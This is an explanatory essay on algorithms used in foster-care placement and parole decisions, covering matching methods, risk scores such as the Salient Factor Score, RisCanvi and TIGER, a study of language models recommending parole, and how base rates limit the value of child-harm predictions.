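Leaving Leo aside, if the worker holds back the Averys' place, Maya loses five points, but holding it saves thirty if someone like Sam arrives. It is worth doing if the chance of that is above one in six. On Tuesday the worker faces the same choice with Leo, who would do twenty points better with the Averys than with the Coles. But if Leo takes the Averys' place, Sam would have no home at all. Holding it back would therefore save sixty points if Sam arrives, and is worth doing if the chance of that is above one in three.

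Economists call the value of a place to later children its "price", though no money changes hands. If there is a 50% chance that Sam will arrive, the Averys' place is worth 15 points more to later children on Monday than the Brooks', half of the 30 points Sam would lose if Maya took it. Subtracting those 15 points reduces Maya's 80 at the Averys' to 65, so her 75 at the Brooks' is better.

Highsmith's method uses prices more cautiously. Caseworkers can rank one home above another or rate them equally good, but they do not have to give numbers. Every child must immediately get one of the best homes available to her, so prices matter only when homes tie for best. If the worker thinks the Averys and the Brooks would suit Maya equally well, the method tends to steer her to the Brooks, because a teenager may need the Averys. If the worker thinks the Averys are even slightly better for Maya, Maya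 goes to the Averys. This answers the lawyer's objection but gives up part of the possible gain.

In the first of two stages, before any child arrives, a program solves a model market. Its inputs are the number of places in each home and the probability that each kind of child will arrive at each time. The program gives every child an allowance of token money, with more for earlier arrivals so that they can always afford their favourite home. It then looks for prices at which the expected demand for each home equals the supply. The prices include a random element because otherwise a tiny change in price could move every undecided child from one home to another at once, and there might be no price at which supply and demand balance.

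In the second stage, the program recalculates as children arrive, using those who have arrived and those expected later. It assigns each child a lottery among homes and draws the result immediately. Children who arrive at the same time never have reason to prefer each other's lotteries.

Highsmith proves that as the number of arrivals in each period grows, the outcome approaches one in which no child could do better without another doing worse, and the incentive to misstate a child's preferences disappears. There is no such guarantee for small numbers, and Highsmith shows that no method that always gives an arriving child one of her best available homes can provide one. A county that places a handful of children a day has far fewer arrivals than the large market in the proof.

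The evidence on small markets comes from simulations. The method made about 10% more matches than a simpler rule that picks at random among a child's favourite homes, and the advantage was about the same in markets of every size. The 10% compares two theoretical procedures rather than real placement rates, because Highsmith had no data yet on the nonprofit's real matches and used the random rule as a stand-in for its text messages. An experiment with real caseworkers is planned. It might also show how much it matters that the basic model gives homes a number of places but no preferences, although real foster parents can turn a child down.

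### Where the quality numbers come from

To fill in a table like the one above, an agency has to estimate the numbers from past placements. Older and simpler systems avoid this by recommending only a level of care, such as an ordinary foster home, a foster home with specialist training, a group home or a residential treatment centre. A worker then has to find a place at that level.

Researchers have studied algorithms that recommend a type of placement much more than algorithms that match children with foster parents. *A Human-Centered Review of the Algorithms used within the U.S. Child Welfare* (Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues, 2020) covers 50 papers and reports on algorithms in American child welfare. Fifteen were about recommending a type of placement and two were about matching, and only one of those two described a system in use. A program called PLACECON was already assisting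 with placement decisions in 1986.

Illinois has used a level-of-care algorithm based on the Child and Adolescent Needs and Strengths (CANS) assessment. A worker rates the child's problems and strengths on a standard scale, and the algorithm converts the ratings into a recommended setting. Brian Chor and co-authors compared its recommendations with the decisions of teams of professionals, who could choose a different setting. Children improved most consistently when the team and the algorithm had agreed. When the team chose a less restrictive setting than the algorithm recommended, the children tended to have milder problems at the start and to improve less.

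These results don't establish that the teams should have followed the algorithm, because nobody assigned children at random to the algorithm's choice or the team's. Children with milder problems have less room to improve, and cases in which everyone agrees are probably clearer in other ways too.

Saxena and colleagues report a different criticism of the CANS algorithm. It keeps only the items with the strongest statistical relation to the outcome, so it may drop an item that hardly matters for most children but is the most important fact about one of them. They also warn that regression models, which fit the average case, tend to do badly on extreme ones. In placement, the extreme cases would be children with very severe needs, who are also the hardest to place and have the most to lose from a bad choice.

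Family-Match ranks individual families for a child, using questionnaires to estimate how compatible they are. The nonprofit Adoption-Share offers it to agencies seeking adoptive parents for children in foster care, a slower decision than an emergency placement. Former researchers from a dating website helped design it. The Associated Press reported in 2023 that Virginia and Georgia had dropped the tool after trials that produced very few adoptions, though both later resumed work with Adoption-Share. Its founder, Thea Ramirez, defended the tool as useful to social workers.

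A low number of adoptions is a bad sign, but it is hard to interpret without knowing how many adoptions the same workers would have arranged for the same children by other means. The children listed are often teenagers or sibling groups, for whom few families come forward. But nobody can check a claim that high-ranked families make better adoptive parents until a good number of them have adopted.

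The economist Alejandro Robinson-Cortés took a third approach. He used confidential records from Los Angeles County to estimate how the chance of a placement breaking down varies with the characteristics of the child and the home, then used the estimates to predict the effects of assigning children differently. His model predicted that if the county's regional offices pooled their homes and children instead of each placing its own, children would pass through fewer homes and live closer to their schools. This is a prediction, not a trial result, but it makes sense because an office with only two free homes has little choice about where to place a child, however good its software is.

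A model can predict breakdown well and still be useless for matching. If it scores each child on ease of placement and each home on quality, then adds the two scores, every possible assignment of three children to three homes has the same total, because each child's score and each home's score count once. Joint assignment helped in the example only because Sam did much better with the Averys than with the Brooks, while Maya did about equally well with both. A useful model has to identify which children do unusually well in which homes. That takes far more data than identifying which children are hard to place, because the agency has only a few past cases of each combination.

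Published models use little of the information about foster parents that matching would require. In the review by Saxena and colleagues, 22 of the 50 papers dealt with placement in some way. Thirty of the 50 used the child's traumatic experiences, but only four used characteristics of the foster parents, such as income or occupation. Two used the foster parents' preferences, one their past performance and one their training. Agencies also face the problem of selective labels, because they can see how a child did in the chosen home but not how the child would have done in another.

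### A placement that lasts

Stability is a convenient outcome for such a model because agencies record when each placement begins and ends. It also matters to children, since a move can mean a new school, new rules at home and the loss of friends.

But a placement can last for bad reasons. A withdrawn child in a cold home may stay for years because she gives nobody any trouble, and a child whose foster father hits him may be too frightened to tell anyone. A good placement can also be short. If a boy leaves after three weeks because his aunt's home has been approved, or because his mother can safely have him back, a model that uses only the dates will count the placement as a failure. The agency can partly correct this by recording why each placement ended, if workers give the reasons honestly.

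Foster parents' records can mislead in the same way. A couple who accept teenagers after three other families have given up on them will have more placements break down than a couple who take only healthy babies. Unless the model accounts for the children each couple accepted, it will rate the first couple as worse and may stop recommending them for the children they are best at helping.

Stability also has to be weighed against other goals, such as keeping sisters together or finding a family that speaks the child's language. To combine these goals in one score, someone has to decide how much stability to give up so that a girl can live with her sister. Past data can show whether siblings placed together move less often, but not how much stability is worth giving up to keep them together.

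### Indiana's pilot

Like Oklahoma, Indiana won one of the federal grants, roughly $600,000 for a three-year pilot starting on 30 September, according to the Indiana Department of Child Services' *DCS to receive grant from ACF* (2026). The money is for building predictive risk models from local data, training staff, setting up oversight, involving communities and evaluating the results. The announcement, dated 17 August, links the grant to a federal initiative to improve the ratio of foster homes to children, but does not mention matching or AI.

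*Indiana DCS Launches Pilot to Match Foster Children Using Algorithm* (2026), an unsigned Focal News article of 1 December, describes the matching plan. The algorithm would look for patterns in successful placements and try to reproduce them. A new interface would show the results to staff and to foster parents, who could presumably see which children the system suggests for them. Harmony Gist, the department's chief of staff, said the present system relies on unstructured, intuitive decisions.

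Gist said that the department's rules on confidential information currently limit its use of AI, but that it would probably use AI "in some capacity" as the technology becomes more accessible over the three years. In the quoted remarks, she did not say what the department would use it for. Ordinary regression can estimate how good each match would be and a standard solver can assign the children, so a matching algorithm does not need a language model. A language model might help by finding details in the case notes, such as a child's fear of dogs. The department could keep the notes confidential by running the model on local machines, as the researchers in Canada did.

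Gist also said that staff would review the matches and override any they thought unsuitable. In StateScoop's *ACF awards $6M for testing predictive analytics in 10 child welfare jurisdictions*, Alex Adams, who heads the federal agency behind the grants, similarly says that the funded projects, some of which concern foster placements, are for "decision support, not decision making". Whether matching software only supports the decision depends partly on how many homes it shows the worker. She can compare five families if the screen gives the reasons for each, but if it shows only one and a child is waiting in the office, she has little reason to look for another.

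Shannon Schumacher runs The Villages, a nonprofit that licenses foster homes and places children for the state. She told Focal News that she hoped the tool would help her staff, who now search by hand, work faster. It could do so even if its predictions are poor, because an accurate list of open places, with each family's limits on age and number of children, would save many useless calls.

The department's announcement does not define a successful placement. That definition will largely determine what the algorithm recommends, and it would be easier to debate before the department builds the model.

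### When there are not enough homes

Joint assignment can find Sam a place that the usual routine would have wasted, but it cannot place more children than there are suitable places. If the Averys stop fostering, a child in the example goes without a home under every possible assignment, and the algorithm can only influence which child that is.

Several states have too few foster homes. Wadhwani reports in *Tennessee lags by most measures in new federal foster care analysis* that Tennessee has 1.7 foster children for every place in a foster home. The federal target is at least one place per child. Children in Tennessee's care spend more than 20% of their time in institutions, twice the national average. Only 16% live with relatives, compared with 42% nationally, so the state might relieve more of the shortage by finding relatives than by ranking the unrelated foster parents on its list.

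Indiana had nearly 11,500 children living away from home in October 2026, slightly fewer than in January 2025, but the number of foster homes had fallen faster. Some children sleep on cots in the department's offices. In 2025, 228 children stayed in an office for more than 23 hours, according to department figures that Focal News reports.

A shortage of foster homes also makes the predictions harder to use. A worker with only one free home will probably place the child there even if the score is poor, because the alternative may be another night on a cot. She might still use the score to decide how much support the family needs. For example, she could arrange a visit in the first week if the predicted chance of breakdown is high.

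Better matching might slowly increase the supply of foster homes, if foster parents who get children they can cope with are less likely to give up. The Administration for Children and Families lists recruiting and retaining caregivers as a separate use for predictive models. But most of what keeps a foster family going costs money, including allowances, training and someone to call at night. In November 2026, *Indiana child welfare agency to need $300M state infusion* (Bonilla Muñiz, 2026) reported on the budget presentation by the department's new director. That $300 million is 500 times the grant for the pilot.

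## Scoring prisoners for parole

Parole scores are much older than the models that child protection agencies use. In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess studied 3,000 men whom Illinois had paroled from three prisons, to find out what distinguished those who stayed out of trouble from those who did not. His method can be done by hand, and federal parole rules still contain a method derived from it.

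### Counting the favourable facts

Burgess took 21 facts from each man's file, including his crime, his age, the length of his sentence, whether he had held a job, the size of his community and his father's nationality. Each man's score was the number of facts in his favour. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) reports that only one of the 68 men who scored at least 16 committed another crime, while 19 of the 25 who scored below five did.

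These two groups made up fewer than one in ten of the men, so we can learn little from them about how well the score worked for the others. Burgess also compared the score with the forecasts of two prison psychiatrists, and later authors give two versions of the result. Recht writes that the score predicted success for any man with at least ten favourable facts. Pollock, in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, quotes different figures from the psychologist Paul Meehl, who used Burgess's work to argue for statistical prediction.

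| Forecaster | Correct when forecasting success | Correct when forecasting failure |
|---|---|---|
| First psychiatrist | 85% | 30% |
| Second psychiatrist | 80% | 51% |
| Burgess's score, according to Recht | 86% | 51% |
| Burgess's score, according to Meehl | 76% | 69% |

The two rows for the score may reflect different cutoffs. A rule that forecasts failure for fewer men tends to be right more often when it does so, but more of the men it forecasts to succeed will fail. In both versions, the score was at least as good as either psychiatrist at forecasting failure, but in Meehl's it was slightly worse than both at forecasting success.

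The psychiatrists could also call a case doubtful, and Burgess did not report how often they did. Their percentages leave out the cases they found hardest, whereas the score gave a forecast for every man. But Burgess tested the score on men whose outcomes he already knew, which is easier than forecasting what will happen to the next group.

Historians and statisticians disagree about the ideas behind this early work. Recht describes Burgess as wanting a more liberal parole system, less exposed to politics and the prejudices of individual officials. *Eugenic Criminology and the Birth of Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice* traces such tools to a theory that blamed crime on the inborn defects of certain groups of people. Burgess's list partly supports both readings. It includes the nationality of a man's father, which no board could openly use today, but also his work record and community,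 which are circumstances rather than inborn traits.

### A score for federal prisoners

Critics soon objected that Burgess gave every fact the same weight, although some facts predict success or failure on parole much better than others. Schuessler traces this objection to the criminologists Sheldon and Eleanor Glueck in 1930. When the United States Board of Parole wanted a score of its own in the 1970s, its researchers still chose Burgess's method.

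*Parole Decision-Making* (Hoffman and Beck, 1974) gives two reasons for using Burgess's method. First, two earlier studies had found that more elaborate methods fitted the original prisoners better but lost this advantage on new ones. Burgess's method avoids this problem by not estimating weights. The developers of the AFST later dealt with it by penalising large weights. Second, Hoffman and Beck wanted arithmetic that a busy official would get right, since a mistake in adding up does as much damage as a flaw in the formula.

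Researchers began with the files of 902 people who left federal prisons in the first half of 1970. They counted an outcome as unfavourable if, within two years, the person received a new sentence of at least 60 days, went back to prison for breaking the conditions of release, or absconded and still had a warrant outstanding. They compared 66 variables with this outcome and kept nine. They rejected some variables that predicted the outcome, such as arrests that had not led to a conviction, because they thought it would be unethical to hold these against an individual prisoner.

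The result was the Salient Factor Score, which originally ran from 0 to 11, with higher scores for better risks. Hoffman and Beck tested it on another 1,581 people released in 1970:

| Category | Score | People | Favourable outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very good | 9–11 | 227 | 91% |
| Good | 6–8 | 459 | 79% |
| Fair | 4–5 | 471 | 68% |
| Poor | 0–3 | 424 | 55% |

The categories are in the right order, but more than half of the people in even the "poor" category succeeded. Hoffman and Beck's results for each score imply an AUC of about 0.67, compared with 0.5 for random scores.

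The board began using the score in November 1973. Officials combined it with a rating of the crime's seriousness to find the customary range of time in prison before release. They could depart from that range, or replace the score with their own judgement, if they explained why in writing.

Two of the nine original items were things a prisoner might be able to change. One gave a point for finishing high school or passing the equivalent exam, and the other for planning to live with a spouse or children after release. Of the people who planned to live with their families, 83% did well, compared with 63% of the others. The later version of the score dropped both items, and its six items are all about the criminal record and the prisoner's age at the time of the crime.

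### One prisoner, item by item

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Paroling policy guidelines* (2013) contains this later version, from 1998, and instructions for scoring it. Scores range from 0 to 10.

Daniel, an invented prisoner, committed a robbery at 24. He had two earlier convictions. The first was for a burglary at 19, for which he spent eight months in custody and was released at 20. The second was for a theft at 22, for which he paid a fine.

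| Item | Daniel's record | Points | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Earlier convictions | Two | 1 | 3 |
| B. Earlier terms of custody over 30 days | One | 1 | 2 |
| C. Age at the crime, combined with earlier terms of custody | 24, one term | 2 | 3 |
| D. At least three years since release from the last term | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| E. Not on probation, on parole, in custody or on the run at the time | Yes | 1 | 1 |
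| F. Aged 41 or over at the crime | No | 0 | 1 |
| Total | | 6 | 10 |

(The maximum is 10 and not 11 because nobody who already has 10 points gets the extra one for age.)

Six points put Daniel in the "good" category. Robbery normally belongs to the fifth of eight levels of seriousness, and the customary time in prison for a "good" score at that level is 36 to 48 months. If the court had put him on probation for the theft and he had still been on it during the robbery, he would have lost the point for item E. His score would then be 5, which is "fair", and the customary range would be a year longer, at 48 to 60 months.

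Even if Daniel earns a diploma in prison, stops drinking and has no disciplinary record, his score will still be 6, because every item describes his life up to the robbery. The score even uses his age on that day, so if he had committed a far more serious crime and came up for parole at 60, it would still treat him as 24. The U.S. Parole Commission's *Paroling, Recommitting, and Supervising Federal Prisoners* (1995) added the point for people aged 41 or over to make predictions for older prisoners more accurate, but this helps only people who were already that old when they committed the crime.

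Daniel's good conduct can still count, but only outside the score. The customary ranges already assume good behaviour and progress in programmes, and examiners can go above or below them. The rules for prisoners from the District of Columbia are more explicit. According to the regulations website CustomsMobile, which last checked them in February 2026, the same score contributes up to three points to a wider total that also covers violence. If a prisoner refuses to take part in programmes, the decision should generally fall in the upper half of the range. A board can therefore use a fixed risk score and still consider a prisoner's conduct, provided that another part of the decision allows for it.

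The sheet's other advantage is that Daniel can check it. Under the instructions, convictions for hitchhiking and vagrancy do not count, a theft does, and an old record drops out after ten years if the person has had no convictions or custody in that time. He can add up the points in his cell and show an examiner where an error lies. Under the rules, examiners should also consider more than the total in some cases. For example, a long crime-free period that falls short of ten years may be a reason to treat someone as a better risk than the score indicates.

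### Adding interviews and dynamic factors

Criminologists divide inputs into static factors, which cannot change, such as age at first arrest, and dynamic factors, which can, such as drug use or housing. Many later tools include both, partly because prison and probation staff want to know what to work on with a prisoner as well as how likely they are to reoffend.

The Level of Service Inventory (LSI), a family of tools that began in Canada, is a widely used example. An assessor interviews the prisoner, reads the file and marks items on criminal history, work, family, friends, alcohol, drugs and attitudes. The total is mostly a count of the problems found, much as in Burgess's method. Each agency that checks the LSI locally chooses its own measure of reoffending, so the tool has no single outcome or time window. COMPAS, a commercial American tool, combines criminal records with a long questionnaire,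 and its general reoffending score predicts a new arrest within two years.

England and Wales have used the Offender Assessment System (OASys) since 2001. Hamilton and Ugwudike described it in 2023 on the academic news site The Conversation. Two of its 12 sections cover the criminal record and current offence, and the other ten cover needs and risks such as housing, employability, relationships, drugs and attitudes. A probation officer fills it in from interviews and a questionnaire completed by the person being assessed. Algorithms then rate the risk of reoffending, defined as a new conviction within two years, separately for different kinds of crime. The same person can be rated a high risk for reoffending in general, a medium risk for violence and a low risk for sexual offences.

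A prisoner can improve an OASys rating by finding somewhere to live or dealing with a drink problem, but officers have considerable discretion in scoring these items. When deciding whether housing is "suitable", for instance, two officers may weigh overcrowding, safety and trouble with neighbours differently. Prisoners also have an incentive to describe their attitudes as better than they are. Hamilton and Ugwudike complain that in more than two decades the government has not given outside scientists the data they need to test the tool's accuracy.

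California's Static Risk Assessment uses a person's age, sex and criminal record, without an interview, to estimate the chance of a felony arrest within three years of release. Completing a course or earning a certificate cannot lower the score. The tool sorts people into levels from 1 to 5. Levels 3, 4 and 5 all mean high risk, for drug, property and violent crime respectively. At its hearings, California's parole board uses a separate rating by a psychologist.

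Catalonia has used a tool called RisCanvi in its prisons since 2009. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) lists its 43 inputs, 20 static and 23 dynamic. A logistic regression, the same kind of formula the AFST uses, combines them into a low, medium or high risk level. The tool predicts whether a person will begin serving a new prison sentence within five years of release.

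The following table puts these tools beside the Salient Factor Score and Louisiana's TIGER.

| Tool | Inputs | Predicted event | Time window | Can a prisoner improve the score? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salient Factor Score (1998) | Criminal record, age at the crime | Parole violation | Two years in the original study | No |
| LSI family | Interview and records, including work, family and attitudes | Each agency chooses | Each agency chooses | Yes |
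| COMPAS | Questionnaire and records | New arrest | Two years | Partly |
| OASys | Interview, self-assessment and records | New conviction | Two years | Partly |
| California Static Risk Assessment | Age, sex, criminal record | Felony arrest | Three years | Not by effort |
| RisCanvi | 43 items on crimes, background, conduct and personality | New prison term | Five years | Sometimes |
| TIGER | Mainly criminal record and work history | Reoffending | Not stated | No, according to a prisoner |

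Because of the differences in the middle columns, a "30% risk" has no fixed meaning until someone specifies the event and the time window. Suppose that a released man is arrested for a burglary and the police let him go when they find the real burglar. He would count as a failure under COMPAS but not under OASys. If he is later convicted of shoplifting and fined, he would count as a failure under OASys but not under RisCanvi, because he did not go to prison. If he commits no crime but goes back to prison for missing appointments with his parole officer, he would count as a failure in the original Salient Factor Score study.

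Singh and Castillo argue against using arrests as the outcome, because a court has not yet examined the evidence and because police arrest some groups more readily than others. (They list OASys among the tools that use arrests, but Hamilton and Ugwudike, whom they cite for this, say it uses reconviction.) Returns to prison are hard to count correctly. Courts are slow, so a man may serve one sentence, go free and then return to prison for a crime he committed before the first sentence began. A careless count would record this as reoffending. Catalan staff work out the outcomes by hand under detailed legal rules, which takes so long that the model often lacks recent data.

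### When progress does not lower the score

A prisoner can act on some of RisCanvi's dynamic factors, such as drug dependence and conflicts with other inmates, but he may have little control over others, such as a lack of money and the distance between his home and the prison. Prison authorities normally decide where to hold him, so a transfer could change one of the inputs to his assessment even if his behaviour stayed the same.

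An improvement is also not guaranteed to lower a prisoner's RisCanvi score. This can happen in any regression with overlapping inputs. Suppose most of the prisoners who completed drug treatment in the past data had very serious addictions, and the other inputs describe the addiction poorly. The formula may then give completed treatment a weight that raises the estimated risk. This could be accurate as a description of past prisoners, but a prisoner who took the course on staff advice would get a worse score for it.

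In the models Singh and Castillo propose as replacements, an improvement in a prisoner's situation can never raise the score. They code every input so that a higher value means a worse situation, and they allow no negative weights. They tested the models on 1,881 people released in 2019, using balanced accuracy, which averages the shares of reoffenders and non-reoffenders correctly identified. A coin toss would get 50%, RisCanvi got 55% and their simplest model got 70%.

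This suggests that a tool can be designed never to punish progress and still outperform the one in use. It does not measure how much accuracy is lost to the restriction, because the new models were also trained on about ten times as many cases and used a different cutoff between the two predictions. Singh and Castillo also found many formulas that predict about equally well, so people choosing among them could take this kind of fairness into account.

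Dynamic scores reward progress, but a prisoner who could not get a place on a programme would score no better than one who refused to take part. Static scores are cheaper, depend less on the assessor's opinion and are harder to fake. They are reasonable for a first estimate but poor for judging whether someone has changed, because they contain no information about change.

### What is known about TIGER

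Louisiana's TIGER score began as a way to decide which prisoners needed help. It grew out of a 2014 federal programme to help states reduce their prison populations, according to a 2025 report by ProPublica, a nonprofit news organisation, and the local newsroom Verite News. The state corrections department and researchers at Louisiana State University developed the score with a $1.75 million federal grant. Keith Nordyke, one of its creators, said it was meant to "treat criminal thinking". Prisons would identify the people most likely to return and give them addiction counselling, therapy and job training.

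The factors ProPublica lists are a person's crimes, work history, age at first arrest, marijuana-related convictions and earlier parole revocations, in which the state returned the person to prison for breaking parole conditions. Most inputs come from the past, and none reflects a prisoner's efforts at rehabilitation in prison. A history of parole violations weighs heavily. Calvin Alexander, whom the tool rated a moderate risk, broke the terms of a parole connected with a drug conviction in 1994 by drinking and staying out after curfew. He is now 70, nearly blind and in a wheelchair, and he had taken anger management classes and enrolled in drug treatment.

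A score like this makes sense for its original purpose, which is to identify the new prisoners who need the most help. Staff can learn a lot about this from prisoners' records, and a man who scores too high gets some counselling he does not need. His score does not need to fall afterwards, because staff have already used it to decide what help to give him.

Parole officials need a different estimate. They need to know how risky a prisoner is after treatment, but TIGER has no input for what he did in treatment. If the counselling works, the score will be too high for the people it helped most. The state began using TIGER in parole decisions in 2018, when board members could still weigh the score against the rest of the file. A 2024 law made a low score a condition of getting a hearing.

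Unlike Daniel's sheet, ProPublica's list does not give the weight of each factor, the boundary between low and moderate risk, or the event and time window that the score predicts. It is also unclear whether the developers tested the tool on older prisoners like Alexander, or on people who had already been through treatment. The corrections department declined several interview requests and did not answer questions about how the state uses the tool. Alexander told the reporters that prisoners had "no idea" how officials arrive at the scores. He said he had learned that nothing he did could change his own.

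### Asking a language model

All the tools above convert information about a prisoner into a list of codes before they calculate anything. A language model could read the file itself, including a warden's letter or a prisoner's account of what he has learned, and recommend whether to release him. *Machine Learning Models in Parole Decision-Making* (2026), a pilot study in the journal Criminal Justice Policy Review, compares recommendations from Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini with human decisions in 150 parole cases involving sexual, drug-related and violent offences.

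Comparing a model's recommendations with officials' decisions measures agreement, not accuracy. If officials refused parole to a man who would never have reoffended, a model that recommended his release would be right but would count as disagreeing with them. A model could also match the officials perfectly by repeating their mistakes. Burgess judged his psychiatrists by a better standard, comparing their forecasts with what the men went on to do.

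A recommendation also mixes a forecast with a moral judgement. Parole boards have to weigh the seriousness of the crime as well as the risk, so a model's recommendation to refuse parole might reflect a high predicted risk of another crime or a judgement that the prisoner has not served long enough. Researchers would learn more by asking the model for the probability of a specific event, such as a new conviction within two years, and comparing its estimates with the records of people who were released. They could include a simple score like Daniel's in the comparison, to see whether reading the whole file improves on adding up six items. They would still not know how the prisoners who were refused parole would have behaved if released.

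With 150 cases, only a large difference between a model's agreement rates on drug cases and violent cases could be distinguished from chance. If the cases are split evenly between the three kinds of offence, each group has 50, and an agreement rate of 80% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way.

Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini are also each names for a series of models, which their makers update every few months. The study appeared online on 8 January 2026, so it tested versions from 2025 or earlier, and its results may not hold for later ones. The wording of the instructions can also change a model's answers. A board that wanted to rely on such a system would have to keep the same version and instructions, and retest the system whenever it changed either.

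## How far a score can be trusted about one person

Developers usually report a risk tool's accuracy as an AUC. The AFST's AUC of 0.76 means that, 76% of the time, it ranks a child who went into care above one who did not. But a screener looking at one family's file wants to know how likely the child is to end up in care. She cannot work that out from the AUC, which can be the same whether placement in care is common or rare.

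Suppose a tool with this AUC produces scores that form two bell curves of equal width, one for people the event happens to and one for everyone else. A cutoff that flags 31% of the first group will also flag 6.7% of the second. The table shows the results of using this tool and cutoff on four populations of 100,000 people each.

| Base rate | Flagged, event happens | Flagged, event does not happen | Positive predictive value |
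|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15,500 | 3,350 | 82% |
| 10% | 3,100 | 6,030 | 34% |
| 1% | 310 | 6,633 | 4.5% |
| 0.1% | 31 | 6,693 | 0.5% |

The tool ranks people equally well in every row, but a flag is right four times out of five in the first row and about once in 200 in the last. Singh and Castillo tested their models on Catalan prisoners, 29% of whom returned to prison, which falls between the first two rows. Agencies have also tried to predict deaths and severe injuries of children, which are much rarer.

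### Predicting deaths in Los Angeles and Illinois

Los Angeles County's child protection department and the software company SAS finished a pilot called Project AURA (Approach to Understanding Risk Assessment) in October 2014. The model scored children already known to the department for the likelihood of a "tragic outcome". Nash (2017), in *Examination of Using Structured Decision Making and Predictive Analytics in Assessing Safety*, told the county's supervisors that it had correctly flagged 171 children and wrongly flagged 3,829. Its positive predictive value, the share of flags that were correct, was therefore about 4%. The flags total exactly 4,000, so the developers may have flagged the 4,000 children with the highest scores.

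Roughly 95% of the model's flags were wrong. *Los Angeles County quietly drops its first child welfare predictive analytics experiment* (2017), a blog post by the campaign group NCCPR, called this a "95 percent false positive rate", but that term means the share of unharmed children whom the model flagged. Nobody can calculate that rate without knowing how many children the model scored. If it scored 100,000, the rate was under 4%.

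The published figures also leave out how many harmed children the model missed. AURA may have ranked children well. If one in 500 of the children it scored came to serious harm, a flagged child was about 20 times as likely to be harmed as the average child. But the department would still have had to look into 4,000 cases to find 171 that involved serious harm. Nash worried that so many false alarms would overwhelm the department, and he criticised SAS for keeping the formula secret. The department dropped the project.

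Nash describes the 3,829 as children who "were not at risk for a negative outcome", but that doesn't follow from the figures. A child can be in danger for a year and come to no harm. The false positives probably included both children in danger and children who were safe, and the outcome data cannot separate them.

The county later adopted a different tool. It sorts new investigations by the probability of future involvement with the child protection system, according to the Los Angeles County Department of Children and Family Services (2024). Such involvement is much more common than a death, so more of the flags will be right, but it is a less direct measure of the harm the county set out to prevent.

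Illinois had a similar problem with rare events and made it worse by presenting the scores as probabilities. Its Rapid Safety Feedback program came from the nonprofit Eckerd Connects and the company Mindshare Technology. Jackson and Marx (2017) reported in the Chicago Tribune article *Data mining program designed to predict child abuse proves unreliable, DCFS says* that the program gave children named in hotline allegations a score from 1 to 100. The state described the score as the risk of death or severe injury within two years. Miller (2017), in *DCFS says it’s scrapping predictive analytics program*, quotes the Tribune as reporting that the program gave more than 4,100 children a probability of 90% or more, and 369 children a probability of 100%.

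If those percentages had been calibrated, at least 3,690 of the 4,100 children would have died or suffered severe injuries within two years. Eckerd Connects did not claim this. It told the Tribune that a score showed how closely a child's case matched past cases of death and severe maltreatment, and that the wording on the state's portal had been confusing.

A person can closely match past cases and still have a low probability of the same outcome. Suppose that 90 of 100 past victims were babies whose families had been investigated several times. A new baby with that history matches 90% of the victims. But if 9,000 other babies had the same history and came to no serious harm, the chance of serious harm for a baby with that history is 90 in 9,090, or about 1%. A caseworker who reads the match as a probability will think the danger is about 90 times as great as it is.

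Eckerd Connects also pointed out that the 4,100 children were less than 3% of the more than 150,000 cases it had analysed. A state may be able to review the cases of 4,100 children, but their small share of the total is unrelated to whether the percentages beside their names were accurate.

The state's data were poor as well. The Tribune found data-entry errors in two cases, and the program did not link investigations of a child to those of siblings or other adults in the home, according to the Associated Press (2017). The department was considering a change in the law so that it could keep records of unproven allegations. Semaj Crosby, a 17-month-old found dead in her home after at least ten investigations, did not have a high score. The model may have had no record of some of those investigations.

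The department's director, Beverly Walker, ended the $366,000 program because it "wasn't predicting any of the bad cases". By then, according to Eckerd, seven other states were using versions of it, including Indiana and Oklahoma. Those two states now have federal money for new predictive models.

A handful of deaths is weak evidence for or against a tool. In Los Angeles, 11-year-old Yonatan A. died after the SDM worksheet rated his family high-risk in four investigations, and Nash concluded that the worksheet "got it right". But the worksheet predicts whether a family will be reported to the agency again, and in a statewide study only 43% of the families it rated high-risk had another investigation within 18 months. To judge a tool, an agency has to count the outcomes of everyone the tool scored, flagged or not, and neither Illinois nor Los Angeles published a full count.

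### Japan's hundred past cases

Japan's Children and Families Agency checked its tool for assessing child abuse cases against the opinions of experienced staff. *A look back at media coverage of AI for child abuse assessment* (Kishimoto and Kudo, 2025) summarises press reports that the government had spent about one billion yen on the tool, which was trained on about 5,000 abuse records. A worker ticked which of 91 items applied to a case, and the tool gave scores from 0 to 100 for the need to take the child into temporary custody and for the chance of further abuse.

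In the autumn of 2024, child guidance centres in ten areas entered 100 of their past cases into the tool. Senior staff judged the custody score about right in 37 cases, too low in 41 and too high in 13, according to *児童相談所業務におけるデジタル技術の利活用の在り方に関する調査研究事業* (Nomura Research Institute, 2025), a study of digital tools in these centres. In eight others, the tool gave a range too wide to use. The expert panel recommended postponing the national launch.

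The staff's explanations show how two very different children could get the same score. A worker ticked the same box for a light scratch as for a mixture of old and new bruises. One past report of something minor counted the same as a series of increasingly serious ones. The form also had no place for facts that made a child safer, such as grandparents who could take him in. Data from more past cases would not have solved this, because the tool could not tell apart children whose forms were identical.

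The test measured disagreement with the tool, although a newspaper headline said that the tool had made mistakes in 60% of cases. Nobody compared the scores with what later happened to the children, and the staff already knew how their offices had handled the cases. The centres had also chosen the cases to cover different kinds of abuse and decisions, so the percentages may not apply to an ordinary week's work.

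One of the panel's conditions for a national launch was that a high-risk case should never get a low score. No tool that works from incomplete information could meet this condition, and the panel did not test whether staff could meet it themselves. Still, staff were right to worry that a misleadingly low score would influence inexperienced colleagues most.

In three cases, staff accepted a wide range as reasonable, for instance because the centre had very little information about the child. A tool that always gives a precise number hides the difference between a child the agency knows well and one it knows almost nothing about.

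### People whose outcomes nobody sees

The Japanese centres could at least have looked up what happened to the children they left at home. In parole, nobody can observe how the people the board refused would have behaved if released, a problem known as selective labels. A model therefore learns mainly from people the board thought safe enough to release, but has to estimate the risk of those the board refused.

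Laqueur and Copus tried to get round this problem in *An algorithmic assessment of parole decisions*, a study of New York's parole board. They took people released on parole between 2012 and 2015 and combined several machine-learning methods to predict any arrest, and any arrest for a violent felony, within three years. They then ranked prisoners by predicted risk and calculated that, by releasing the lowest-risk prisoners first, the board could have more than doubled its release rate while keeping the arrest rate the same. They call this estimate conservative.

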